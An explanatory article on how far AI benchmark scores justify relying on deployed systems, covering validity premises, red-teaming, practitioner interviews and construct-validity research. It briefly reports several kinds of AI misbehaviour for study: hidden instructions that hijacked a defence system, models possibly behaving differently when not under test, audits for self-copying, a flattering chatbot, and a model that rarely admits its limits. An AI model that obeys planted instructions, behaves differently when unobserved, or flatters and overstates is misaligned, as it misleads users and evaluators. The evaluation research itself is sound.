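# Benchmarks as grounds for confidence in deployed frontier AI systems

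## What a benchmark is and how a score becomes a reason to rely on a system

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models, and developers advertise the scores when they release a model. Buyers, regulators and ordinary users then see those scores presented as evidence about frontier AI systems, which are general-purpose models at or near the state of the art, together with the software and safeguards around them. A score records how a model did on a particular set of questions on one occasion. People who rely on the system expect it to do well on other questions and under other conditions, and the score supports that expectation only when combined with further assumptions.

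### The parts of a benchmark

GSM8K is a benchmark of school mathematics for language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides it into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. The phenomenon is the abstract quality of interest, in this case multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems. The metric is exact match, which gives credit only if an answer equals the stored one.

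Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item. An invented item in the style of GSM8K might be "A baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and half as many in the afternoon, at 3 dollars a loaf. How much money does she take?" Only the final answer is scored, so a model can get the point for answering 54 even if its working was muddled, or miss it by reasoning well and then slipping in the last multiplication. Nobody can observe reasoning ability directly, so evaluators use the number of correct final answers as a measure of it.

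Definitions of "benchmark" vary slightly. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, reserve the word for a dataset and metric that a community of researchers has adopted as a shared basis for comparison. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the ten government members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses "evaluation" for a single test of this kind and notes that many people call it a benchmark.

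The metric turns many graded answers into one number. In the simplest case, each item earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the score is the average. When an item has no single correct wording, as with a medical explanation, testers use human graders or an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Models also answer differently from run to run, so testers often repeat each item and must then choose what to count. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* contrasts pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, with pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If attempts are independent, a system that succeeds on 75 per cent of them has a pass@3 of about 98 per cent and a pass^3 of about 42 per cent. A programmer who can try three drafts and keep one that works may care about pass@3, while pass^k matters more to a customer who needs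 a right answer every time.

The harness is the software, prompts, tools and settings through which a tester runs a model on a benchmark. It matters most for agents, which are systems that take a series of actions with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Anthropic's guide distinguishes the evaluation harness, which assigns tasks, records what happens and grades it, from the agent harness or scaffold, which lets the model call tools and act on the results. A test of an agent therefore measures the model and scaffold together. Grading also differs for agents. When a flight-booking agent says it has booked a flight, for example, the grader checks the reservation database for the booking.

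Few people use a bare model in daily life. They use a system, which combines a model with instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, and perhaps a search of the organisation's own documents. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), much evaluation research has concentrated on models, although people use the applications that others build on them. The UK AI Security Institute reports a consensus that evaluators should test systems too, but no settled view yet on how to do it.

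Benchmarks were first used to help buyers compare computers. Raji and colleagues recount that a commercial series of reports began comparing computers on standard tasks in 1962, and that by 1976 benchmarking was common enough that the US government used standard test programs when it bought machines. AI researchers adopted the practice in the 1980s, after the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a main funder of early AI, had seen them promise far more than they delivered. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes DARPA's response, which was to give all competitors the same public training data and then test their programs on data that nobody had trained on. *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), a Quanta Magazine interview with the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, dates DARPA's first speech-recognition benchmark to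 1987 and reports that the leading AI of the day could not beat plain statistical methods on it. The next turning point was ImageNet, a competition to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Before 2012 the best error rate was 25.8 per cent. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) relates that a neural network called AlexNet then reduced it to 16.4 per cent, about ten points below the runner-up, and that by 2014 nearly every entrant used the same family of methods. Later benchmarks were meant to measure broader abilities. GLUE combined several language tasks to test general language understanding, MMLU posed multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and SWE-bench Verified now gives agents real problem reports from software projects and runs each project's tests on their fixes. Many of these benchmarks supply only test items because developers train their models on text from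 elsewhere, so the benchmark's creators no longer control the training data.

### Red-teaming, field trials and audits

A benchmark gives every model the same prepared items. In red-teaming, people attack a system by improvising, following up whatever works and trying to make it break its own rules. In a field trial, people use the system for ordinary purposes in realistic conditions while researchers record what happens. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) ran a pilot that tested AI applications with fixed prompts, then red-teaming, then field testing. For a meal planner, the fixed prompts included a request for hamburgers and hot dogs suitable for someone with a nut allergy. Red-teamers tried to get it to suggest recipes with forbidden ingredients. Field testers planned meals around their own diets and filled in a questionnaire.

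The results differed by method. NIST's example scores go up to 10, and a higher score means a greater risk that the output fails the requirements of its intended use. Based on annotators' labels alone, a travel planner scored 0.72 under fixed prompts, 3.52 under red-teaming and 3.06 in the field. The meal planner scored highest under fixed prompts, at 6.30, compared with 3.74 under red-teaming and 3.56 in the field. Annotators answered slightly different questions for each method, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Still, a reader who saw only the fixed-prompt result would have thought the travel planner nearly free of this risk.

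An audit is an inquiry by an independent party. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes audits as deeper assessments that focus on risks, while evaluations cover capabilities more broadly. Its example is the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that examined Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities such as accumulating resources or copying themselves. The work needed full-time help from Anthropic. Auditors may well run benchmarks, but they can also investigate suspicions that arise during the audit.

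A benchmark is narrow, but anyone who has its items and harness can run the same test on next month's model and compare the new score with the old one. Red-teaming did not allow this kind of comparison in 2023, when Anthropic called it "more art than science" and noted that the process had no standard form.

### Who has to decide

A stakeholder is anyone who must decide whether to use, buy, insure, regulate or accept an AI system. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an announcement of draft guidance from January 2026, names business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the people who use evaluation reports. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people from policy, academic research, industrial research and product development about their use of benchmarks. With insurers and the public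 added, the list looks like this:

| Stakeholder | Decision |
|---|---|
| Developer | Whether to release a model, and with which safeguards |
| Buyer | Which system to purchase, or whether to purchase one at all |
| Integrator, who builds an application on someone else's model | Which model to build on, and when to replace it |
| Professional user, such as a doctor or an engineer | When to act on an answer without checking it |
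| Regulator | Whether to permit a use, restrict it or demand more tests |
| Insurer | Whether to cover the harm a system may cause, and at what price |
| Member of the public | Whether to accept the system's part in their care, schooling or dealings with the state |

Researchers appear in the interviews but not in the table, because they mostly want to know which of two methods is better, and a ranking is enough for that. A regulator or a doctor needs to know whether a system's absolute level of performance is good enough for a particular use. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) accordingly starts from the organisation's objectives and builds the tests around them. With a public benchmark, somebody else has already chosen the items, usually without any one buyer's purpose in mind.

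### The eight premises

A good benchmark score can be meaningless. Anthropic once ran its models on BBQ, a benchmark that measures social bias on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Some models scored 0, and the staff felt optimistic until one of the benchmark's developers asked whether they had checked that the models were answering the questions. In fact, the models were not answering them. The scores had been calculated correctly, but the staff had implicitly assumed that a 0 came from fair answers rather than a lack of answers.

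Freiesleben and Zezulka put the general point in a formula that they adapt from the theory of psychological testing:

M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for additional assumptions, and I for the inference somebody wants to draw. The scores imply the conclusion only in combination with the assumptions. The advice to researchers is to state the inference, list the conditions it needs, collect evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

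Concluding from a benchmark score that a system should be relied on for a particular job requires eight assumptions. Suppose a hospital wants software to summarise patients' records for its emergency department, and its managers choose the model with the highest score on a benchmark of medical examination questions. That model scored 92 per cent, and the runner-up scored 89.

1. The score measures the quality it names. The 92 per cent has to reflect medical knowledge, and not a knack for eliminating unlikely options in a multiple-choice question.
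2. That quality is the one the decision turns on. The emergency department needs faithful summaries of long records, so the managers are assuming that a model with more medical knowledge will also write better summaries.
3. The items and the grading are correct. The answer key must agree with sound clinical practice, and the grading program must not reject good answers because of their wording.
4. The number is precise enough and comes from the system that the buyer will use. The three points between the two models must exceed what chance would produce, and the tested version must match the one on the hospital's computers, down to its instructions and filters.
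5. The ability that the score stands for earned the score. If the examination questions and their answers were in the training data, the model may have recalled them without being able to work out a new case.
6. Success on the test carries over to use. The model must cope as well with real records, full of abbreviations, gaps and contradictions, as it did with tidy examination questions.
7. The system behaves untested as it does under test. It must take the same care over a record on an ordinary night shift as over an item that looks like part of an examination.
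8. Someone on whom the reader can rely reports the result in full. The vendor profits from the sale, so the managers need to know about the runs that went badly, or to hear from a tester with nothing to gain.

The case is invented, but hospitals have had this problem. Hardy and colleagues cite a study of five AI tools in a US hospital. Experts had labelled the data used to measure the tools' accuracy, but none of the tools met the expectations that those measurements had raised.

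Freiesleben and Zezulka, following the measurement theorist Michael Kane, compare such inferential steps to the spans of a bridge, because the inference can fail if a single step does, even when the others hold. If a hospital manager thinks each of the eight premises is 90 per cent likely and treats them as independent, the chance that all eight hold is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent. Real premises are neither independent nor simply true or false, so the figure only illustrates how modest doubts add up. The premises also differ in who can check them. The hospital can compare version numbers and try the software on its own records, but it cannot search the developer's training data for examination questions.

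A benchmark score can still be useful when one of the premises behind it is weakened. In 2019 researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set by the original method and ran existing models on the new pictures. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse, but their ranking stayed the same. The old scores therefore predicted which model was better, but were a poor guide to the error rate on new images. Such evidence could help a hospital that has already decided to buy one of two products. It would not help a hospital decide whether to install such software at all, because that decision requires the error rate.

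Even if all eight premises hold, the managers still have to turn the score into a decision. Freiesleben and Zezulka set separate conditions for this step. The rule for acting on a score should reflect how good or bad its consequences are, treat subgroups fairly and not harm the wider system. A benchmark may count a missed drug allergy and a missed childhood fracture as one error each, though missing the allergy can be fatal. A system that averages 92 per cent may score much lower for children or patients with rare diseases. If every hospital in a region buys the top-scoring model, its mistakes will affect all of them at once.

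## What confidence a score can justify, and how people use scores in practice

The hospital managers in the example above must decide how much confidence to place in software that scored 92 per cent. The answer depends on the claim they want to support. The claim that the model is better than its rival needs weaker premises than the claim that it is good enough for their emergency department. In interviews, people who select AI systems mostly say that they use scores to compare models and want other evidence before they deploy one.

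### Trust, trustworthiness and justified confidence

To trust a system is to expect it to do well and be willing to depend on it, while trustworthiness is a property of the system. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) asked 18 senior practitioners what trustworthiness meant to them. They largely agreed that a trustworthy system does its job, does it consistently and does nothing else. An average benchmark score is mainly evidence about whether the system does its job. It shows little about consistency unless testers repeat the items, and little about unwanted behaviour unless some items were written to look for it. One practitioner, who develops crew-planning software for airlines, said the trouble with output that is right eight times out of ten is that the user does not know which two answers are wrong.

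People can trust an unreliable system, which researchers call over-reliance or automation bias, and they can ignore an excellent one. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) gives the usual ideal, which is that users should match their trust to how trustworthy the system is. But nobody can observe trustworthiness directly, so confidence is justified when people rely on a system in proportion to the evidence they have. A hospital manager who buys software because a friend liked it is guessing, even if the product turns out to be excellent. If the manager instead tests it carefully on a thousand of the hospital's own records and it does well, there is good reason to rely on it, though it may still disappoint.

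How useful a score is also depends on how people rely on the system. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) contrasts decision support, where the user chooses case by case whether to follow the system, with tasks such as autonomous driving, where the user has to accept or refuse the system as a whole. Because a benchmark score is an average over many items, it is more useful for deciding about the whole system. A doctor who knows that the software scored 92 per cent has a rough idea of how often to expect mistakes, but cannot tell from the score whether a particular summary contains one.

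### Comparative and absolute claims

Suppose that the measured score S of a model is its true performance T, plus an error c that affects every model on the benchmark equally, plus an error e that is peculiar to that model. For models A and B:

S(A) = T(A) + c + e(A)

S(B) = T(B) + c + e(B)

S(A) − S(B) = [T(A) − T(B)] + [e(A) − e(B)]

An error that affects two models equally cancels out when their scores are compared. If mistakes in the answer key lower every score by five points, a model whose correct score is 90 gets 85 and one whose correct score is 84 gets 79, so the six-point gap is still right. But a buyer who requires at least 88 would wrongly reject the better model. An error that differs in size between models can still preserve their ranking, for example if it squeezes all the scores together. The ranking also survived when researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test and every model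 did worse.

An absolute claim also needs a standard to compare the score with. An engineer whom Hardy and colleagues interviewed gave the example of a legal benchmark on which all the models score between 70 and 80 per cent. Those scores could be very good if human lawyers score 60, or unacceptable if the work requires 95 or 99. Several other interviewees wanted benchmarks to include a human baseline for this reason.

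Comparisons still need some of the eight premises. If the benchmark measures only examination technique, the hospital cannot use the scores to learn which model writes better summaries. Errors that affect only one model also do not cancel out. For example, one model may have seen the questions in training, or the prompt may happen to suit it. Another interviewee compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for following one person from week to week but is little help in judging which of two people is healthier. By the same reasoning, successive versions of one product, run in the same harness, probably share more of their errors than products from different companies do.

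Even a comparison between two versions of one model can mislead. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) examined 119 changes to models, such as a move to a larger model or a new prompt, and compared the change in accuracy with the change in the share of questions the model could answer reliably. The same gain in accuracy sometimes meant the model had become more reliable and sometimes only that it did better on the benchmark's own wording. Larger gains and losses on individual questions could also offset each other, leaving only a small change in overall accuracy.

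### How researchers, product teams and policy staff use scores

Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024 and presented the results at a 2025 conference on intelligent user interfaces. Eight participants worked in research, eight in product development or investment, and three in policy. All 19 used benchmarks to compare models, but few treated a score as a measure of absolute ability.

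Researchers often needed only a better score, because they used benchmarks to find out whether a new method improved on the old ones. One team leader said that a paper will not get published if its method does not beat the benchmark. Product teams used scores to catch mistakes. When a score fell from one version to the next, engineers looked for what they had broken, but they did not accept a higher score as proof that a product was ready. One research scientist said he got nervous when colleagues proposed a launch based on a benchmark, because nobody could know how people would use the model. Many participants were building tests for their own uses. One company had dropped automatic tests and inspected outputs by hand, because the improvements it cared about were too subtle for a program to grade. Policy staff wanted to know what a model could do in absolute terms, but found that existing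 benchmarks rarely provided this information.

Hardy and colleagues conclude that a low score can stop a deployment, but a high score does not secure one. A research engineer they interviewed called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. However, a software developer said he had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide against launching it, because of a benchmark. Scores still seem to have had some effect. The researchers labelled 10 passages in the interview transcripts as describing a decision made directly on a benchmark result, 14 as describing a decision influenced by one, and only 2 as describing no influence. These are counts of passages, so one participant could account for several.

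Academics also differ from one another in how they use leaderboards, the public tables that rank models by score. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers for *The Trust Paradox*. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, and seven chose models mainly on the recommendation of colleagues and others they trusted. Those who knew the rankings distrusted them but still used them as a rough guide. Researchers in natural language processing felt pressure to compare their work with the top models, while those in human–computer interaction, systems and privacy reported none. This fits the accounts that Hardy and colleagues collected, because the pressure is strongest where a paper's acceptance depends on a benchmark result.

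Practitioners elsewhere have been just as sceptical. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) cites earlier work in which practitioners called standard benchmarks "useless" for their own products. It also describes a study of people who evaluate text-generating systems, based on 18 interviews and 61 survey responses. In that study, 71 per cent trusted manual inspection more than automated methods, and 77 per cent ran evaluations mainly to report results in academic papers rather than to guide deployment.

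Interview samples this small cannot show how common these habits are, though they are better evidence of the reasons people give. If Hardy and colleagues had picked 19 practitioners at random and all had given the same answer, about 15 per cent of all practitioners could still disagree, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With three policy staff, the figure would be 63 per cent. The sample was not random, because the researchers recruited through their own networks, social media and referrals, and it included few people who had decided against using benchmarks. People may also describe their decisions as more careful than they were.

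### Why a low score can be more informative than a high one

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, shows that it can be reasonable to reject a model for a low score without treating a high score as enough to deploy one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before seeing any score a buyer thinks a model has a 50 per cent chance of being fit for the job, and that a fit model has a 95 per cent chance of scoring high on some benchmark, while an unfit model has a 60 per cent chance. Out of 200 such models, 100 are fit, and 95 of those score high. Of the 100 unfit models, 60 also score high. So 155 models score high, and 95 of them, or about 61 per cent, are fit. Of the 45 that score low, only 5, or about 11 per cent, are fit.

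P(fit | high) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.5) ≈ 0.61

P(fit | low) = (0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11

A high score raises the buyer's confidence by only 11 percentage points, because most unfit models also get one, while a low score cuts it by 39. A high score would raise the buyer's confidence to 90 per cent only if no more than about one in ten unfit models got one. High scores on three benchmarks of the same quality would raise it to about 80 per cent if the results were independent. But models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so the real gain would be smaller.

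The asymmetry depends on the benchmark. On a very hard one, perhaps 40 per cent of suitable models and only 2 per cent of unsuitable models would score high. A high score would then raise the probability that a model is suitable from 50 to about 95 per cent, while a low score would lower it only to 38 per cent. Product teams and policy staff seem to regard public benchmarks as closer to easy ones, which unsuitable models can often pass. The same arithmetic supports a developer's decision to stop a release after a failed behavioural test, provided that suitable models would nearly always pass it.

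Bayes' rule gives a probability, but the decision also depends on how bad a mistake would be. A buyer with five other candidates loses little by dropping one that scored badly. Deploying an unfit model in a hospital could hurt people, so the managers may reasonably demand a probability far above 61 per cent before deploying it.

### How Amsterdam turned values into measurements

*From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) describes how the City of Amsterdam set out to help its staff choose language models, starting with what they cared about. The city set up an advisory board of nine of its own experts, including AI project managers, policymakers, a diversity and inclusion officer and a sustainability officer. Seven of them answered a questionnaire in March 2025, which began with an open question about which values mattered when a government uses language models and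 then had them rate ten listed values from 1 to 5. Six gave inclusion the top mark, and five gave it to factuality. Cost averaged 3.7, and knowledge of Dutch culture and of the city's own data was rated lowest.

The group then made the values more precise through discussion. Members said they could accept a model that failed to answer, as long as it was honest about its limits, so the team made honesty a separate dimension from factuality. They took inclusion to mean that a model should respond the same way whatever the user's gender, religion or origin.

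The team also interviewed 18 people across the city, including data scientists, product owners, managers and policymakers. Even those with technical skills found existing leaderboards hard to use. They did not know benchmarks such as MMLU and could not work out what a score would mean for their own project. A policymaker cannot tell from an MMLU score of 88 per cent, for example, whether a model can draft a letter to a resident. The interviewees added that raw scores would tempt them to pick the highest-scoring model, even if another would work as well in practice and suit the city's values better.

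The resulting public overview covers more than 30 models on six dimensions:

| Dimension | What the team measured | How the overview shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use | Electricity for a thousand prompts, on models the city could run itself | The figure itself |
| Social bias | Stereotyped answers about age and disability, and unequal treatment by gender and origin in simulated hiring | A separate icon for each of the four |
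| Factuality | Answers to Dutch translations of three multiple-choice benchmarks | A rating from 1 to 5 |
| Honesty | Whether the model admits its limits on 530 Dutch prompts, such as questions with a false premise | A rating from 1 to 5 |
| Training data | How much the developer has disclosed | Open, described or closed |
| Cost | Estimated price of a thousand prompts | The figure itself |

The team also tested two everyday uses, simplifying official text and summarising documents. The list depended partly on what the team could measure. Safety was one of the ten values on the questionnaire, but the first version has no safety tests.

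No model came first on everything. GPT-5 had the highest factuality score, 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the lowest honesty score, 0.14. The older GPT-4o scored 0.43 for honesty. The team ran models with step-by-step reasoning turned off or set as low as possible, so these figures may not hold for GPT-5 as most people use it. They still support the board's separate scores for factuality and honesty, because a buyer who looked only at factuality would have chosen the model least likely to admit when it could not answer.

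A further 429 users of the city's internal chatbot answered similar questions. They rated quality and factuality far above everything else, and sustainability and inclusion much lower than the experts had. Samson and colleagues suggest that users concentrate on their tasks and may not yet be aware of the wider risks, though the team did not investigate the cause. Users may instead have understood the risks and weighed them differently, since they have to correct bad answers. The team used the survey mainly to check that it had left nothing important out, so the experts' priorities shaped the overview. The team recommends giving users more say next time.

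The ratings make scores easier to read and discourage people from choosing a model because of a one-point difference, which the team thinks rarely matters to a city's decision. But a 4 out of 5 for factuality does not establish that a model is good enough for letters about benefits, because the team did not base the scale on what that task requires. Samson and colleagues accept that reducing honesty or bias to a single rating is questionable in theory. They recommend using the overview to draw up a shortlist, then testing those models on the actual task and asking experts in the field.

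### Four ways that organisations establish trust

The 18 practitioners interviewed for the study by Bosch and colleagues agreed on what a trustworthy system is, but they used different approaches to decide whether their own systems were trustworthy. Three research teams, in Sweden, Italy and the United States, interviewed them in March and April 2026. The practitioners worked in telecommunications, defence, cars, aviation, banking, energy, government and business software, and all were using generative AI to develop software or building it into their products. The researchers sorted the practitioners' approaches into four kinds, and many organisations combined several.

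People come to trust a system in operation by watching its results. A developer of airline crew-planning software pointed out that airlines have relied for decades on optimisation programs whose workings they cannot see, and judge them by the schedules they produce. Judging by results works best when mistakes show up quickly. He found AI most valuable for repairing a disrupted schedule, where feedback comes in seconds, and least valuable for monthly planning, where it takes weeks. A benchmark score may help such a company choose a model to try, but the company becomes confident in the model later, by seeing how it performs in use.

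Engineering trust comes from staged tests, reviews and risk analysis. A consultant on underwater vehicles described breaking a customer's wish for one-button operation into about 250 parts and taking each one seriously. Engineers once gave a 5-million-dollar vehicle more autonomy without repeating the controlled tests, and it went off course after its third obstacle and triggered its emergency stop. Benchmarks can contribute to such testing, but they cannot establish very low failure rates. A software architect for driver-assistance systems works towards one failure per 100 million hours. A benchmark of a few thousand items cannot demonstrate that rate, and he said his field does not yet have the methods to demonstrate it for AI.

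Statistical trust means accepting that outputs vary, as long as the variation stays within limits. A defence architect said an agent need not be right first time if it can retry quickly until the result is close enough. This is the approach most like benchmarking, because both measure success as a rate. But his organisation also has to watch for changes after deployment. In an internal test, hidden instructions made its system talk about puppies instead of ships, and the only remedy was a full reset that erased what the system had learned.

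In containment-based trust, people treat the model as unreliable and put safeguards around it. For example, a manager of a national government's digital platform had a rule that the language model must never receive real personal data. A high score adds little confidence that the data are safe here, because the protection should work even if the model behaves badly.

These categories come from a study of software engineering, and a hospital or an insurer might establish trust in other ways, such as auditing or certification. Most participants were architects and technical leaders, many of them at large organisations in Europe and North America. Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that few legal or compliance staff took part, and that another team might have drawn different categories from the same interviews.

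### Whether a stated score changes what people do

Interviews record what people say about scores, but an experiment is needed to show whether a published score changes how much they rely on a system. Researchers would have to show the score to some people, withhold it from others, and compare how often each group follows the system's advice. A search of preprints found no such experiment using current models' benchmark scores, though one may exist.

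Older experiments have tested the effects of similar figures. According to *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), several found that people can rely more on a decision aid after learning its accuracy. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on detecting lies, some participants learned before their final guess that the AI had been right in only one of five cases. That figure described the task they were doing, whereas a benchmark score usually comes from a different task, so people would also have to judge how far it applies to theirs. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) describes an experiment in which some of the 72 participants saw how confident the AI was in each prediction. When that confidence was above 80 per cent, they followed the AI more often than participants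 who did not see it. A figure for each prediction could help a user decide about a single case, which a benchmark average cannot do.

One experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used a more recent model, GPT-5. Participants made decisions after another person or the model had argued with them about the answer, and they received feedback. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to a system while using it, not to a published score.

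People's stated trust in a system can also change with little change in their behavior. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Explicit warnings about the flattery lowered their stated trust in its performance by about a tenth of a standard deviation, but had limited effect on how much its advice influenced them. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews research on certificates and quality labels, which has found mixed effects even on stated trust. An experiment on benchmark scores would therefore have to record both whether people said they trusted the system and whether they followed its advice.

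## Whether a score measures the quality it names

The managers who chose the model with 92 per cent on medical examination questions assumed that the score reflected medical knowledge. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the quality that a benchmark claims to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where a construct is a quality, such as a personality trait, that researchers test for but cannot observe directly. Language models pose the same problem. Kearns argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) that users and policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics, because they may want it to price insurance or teach children, and do not really care how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark.

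### Kinds of construct validity

Researchers divide construct validity into several kinds, which call for different evidence. The examples below are invented.

| Kind | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the test look like a test of the quality? | Questions about drug doses look like a test of medical knowledge. |
| Content validity | Do the items cover every important part of the quality? | A programming benchmark made only of short puzzles leaves out finding faults in old code. |
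| Predictive validity | Do the scores predict later performance? | Models with higher scores on a customer-service benchmark go on to settle more real complaints. |
| Ecological validity | Does the test resemble the setting of real use? | Untidy patient records resemble a hospital's work more than textbook cases do. |
| Convergent validity | Do the scores agree with other tests of the same quality? | Models that do well on one mathematics benchmark also do well on another. |
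| Discriminant validity | Do the scores differ from tests of other qualities? | A bias benchmark ranks models differently from a reasoning benchmark. |

Face validity is the easiest kind to establish but the weakest evidence, because a test can look right and still measure the wrong skill. Predictive and ecological validity depend on comparisons with real use, which fall under the sixth premise. Convergent and discriminant validity require scores from many models on many benchmarks, and researchers have only recently collected enough scores to check on a large scale whether benchmarks measure the qualities they are named for.

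### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and their co-authors studied how often benchmark developers give evidence of construct validity. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. They then used GPT-4o mini to remove articles that did not test what language models can do, did not introduce a benchmark, or needed audio or video. Human reviewers kept 445 of the remaining 522.

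The 29 reviewers were experts in the field, and each article had one main reviewer, who answered a fixed set of questions about the benchmark's phenomenon, task, metric and claims. To see how far the answers depended on the reviewer, the team had 46 articles reviewed twice and calculated kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

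Agreement between reviewers was moderate, with a mean kappa of 0.524. A kappa of 0 means that they agreed no more often than chance would produce, and 1 means that they always agreed. For a question with four possible answers and chance agreement of 25 per cent, a kappa of 0.524 would mean that two reviewers chose the same answer about 64 per cent of the time. The percentages in the review are therefore good enough to show which practices are common and which are rare, but a difference of a few points means little.

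Of the 445 articles, 78.2 per cent defined the phenomenon they set out to measure. Reviewers judged 47.8 per cent of those definitions to be contested, as with "harmlessness", which people understand in different ways. Only about 41 per cent of all the articles therefore had a definition that most researchers would accept. Just over half of the articles (53.4 per cent) offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, under a generous standard that could count an argument that the tasks resembled real programming. Testing convergent validity requires comparing a benchmark with others that measure similar phenomena, and 35.2 per cent of the articles did this. Only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

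About 39 per cent of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever data are at hand. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them would not predict how well it handles large numbers.

A benchmark may be valid even if its builder gives no evidence that it is, so the review is better evidence about research practice than about how many benchmarks are invalid. It also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some that developers may use to advertise models.

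### Eight recommendations, and GSM8K as an example

Bean and colleagues give benchmark builders eight recommendations, each with a checklist:

1. Define the phenomenon, state what it leaves out, and measure its parts separately.
2. Measure only that phenomenon. If a strict answer format trips up some models, test their command of the format separately.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of the task, and include variations in wording that are known to upset language models.
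4. When reusing an older dataset, report its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. Prepare for contamination, the presence of test items in training data, by checking for it and keeping some items back.
6. Report the sample size and the uncertainty of the scores.
7. Study the errors to learn whether models fail for want of the phenomenon or for some other reason.
8. Justify each step from the definition to the task, the metric and the final claim.

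Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. Its creators described the problems as a way to probe informal reasoning and said that the difficulty came from combining reading comprehension with logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues suggest measuring how much each skill contributes, for example by marking how heavily each problem depends on it.

A model also loses the whole point if it makes an arithmetic slip. GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator, but other testers might not, so two laboratories could report different scores for the same reasoning ability. Bean and colleagues suggest accepting a mathematical expression as the answer and letting the grading program evaluate it. A model that answered (12 + 6) × 3 to the invented item about the baker would then get the point.

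They judge GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics, though contamination has probably raised scores over the years. Citing the same score as evidence of general logical reasoning requires a further argument, which the benchmark's creators did not supply. Construct validity thus depends on the claim as well as the test, so a score that supports a narrow claim may give little support to a broad one.

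### Testing labels with rank correlations

While Bean and colleagues examined what builders wrote about their benchmarks, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examined how models score on them. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the other, and the two sets of scores should agree more closely with each other than with scores on a bias benchmark.

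The team ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 testing capabilities and 39 testing safety. Benchmark builders describe what they measure in different ways, so the researchers gave each benchmark one of 11 broader labels, such as reasoning, knowledge, refusal or bias. They then set eight benchmarks aside, leaving 48. On four of the eight, the best models scored barely better than the median one. On the other four, scores depended on whether a model used the expected answer format. The instructions for one of these called for a single-word reply, but the answer key had two-word routes such as "west north" for 52 items, and 47 models got none of the 52 right.

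The comparison then went as follows:

1. Rank all the models by their score on each benchmark.
2. For every pair of benchmarks, calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 when the order is the same, −1 when one order is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated.
3. Average the correlations of pairs that share a label. A high average suggests that the benchmarks measure something in common.
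4. Average the correlations of pairs with different labels. If the labels stand for different qualities, this average should be lower.
5. Repeat the calculation on many random samples of model families to estimate the uncertainty. Sampling whole families matters because closely related models tend to score alike.

When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation for n models is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

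where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose that four models come first, second, third and fourth on one benchmark, and the first two swap places on another. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

The procedure adapts a method that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published in 1959. They measured every trait by every method, for instance anxiety and sociability each by questionnaire and by interview, and compared the results. AI benchmarks do not cover every combination of trait and method, and nobody has validated a reasoning benchmark well enough for it to serve as the standard for others. Desai and colleagues therefore compared each benchmark with a group of similar ones.

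### What the item-level check adds

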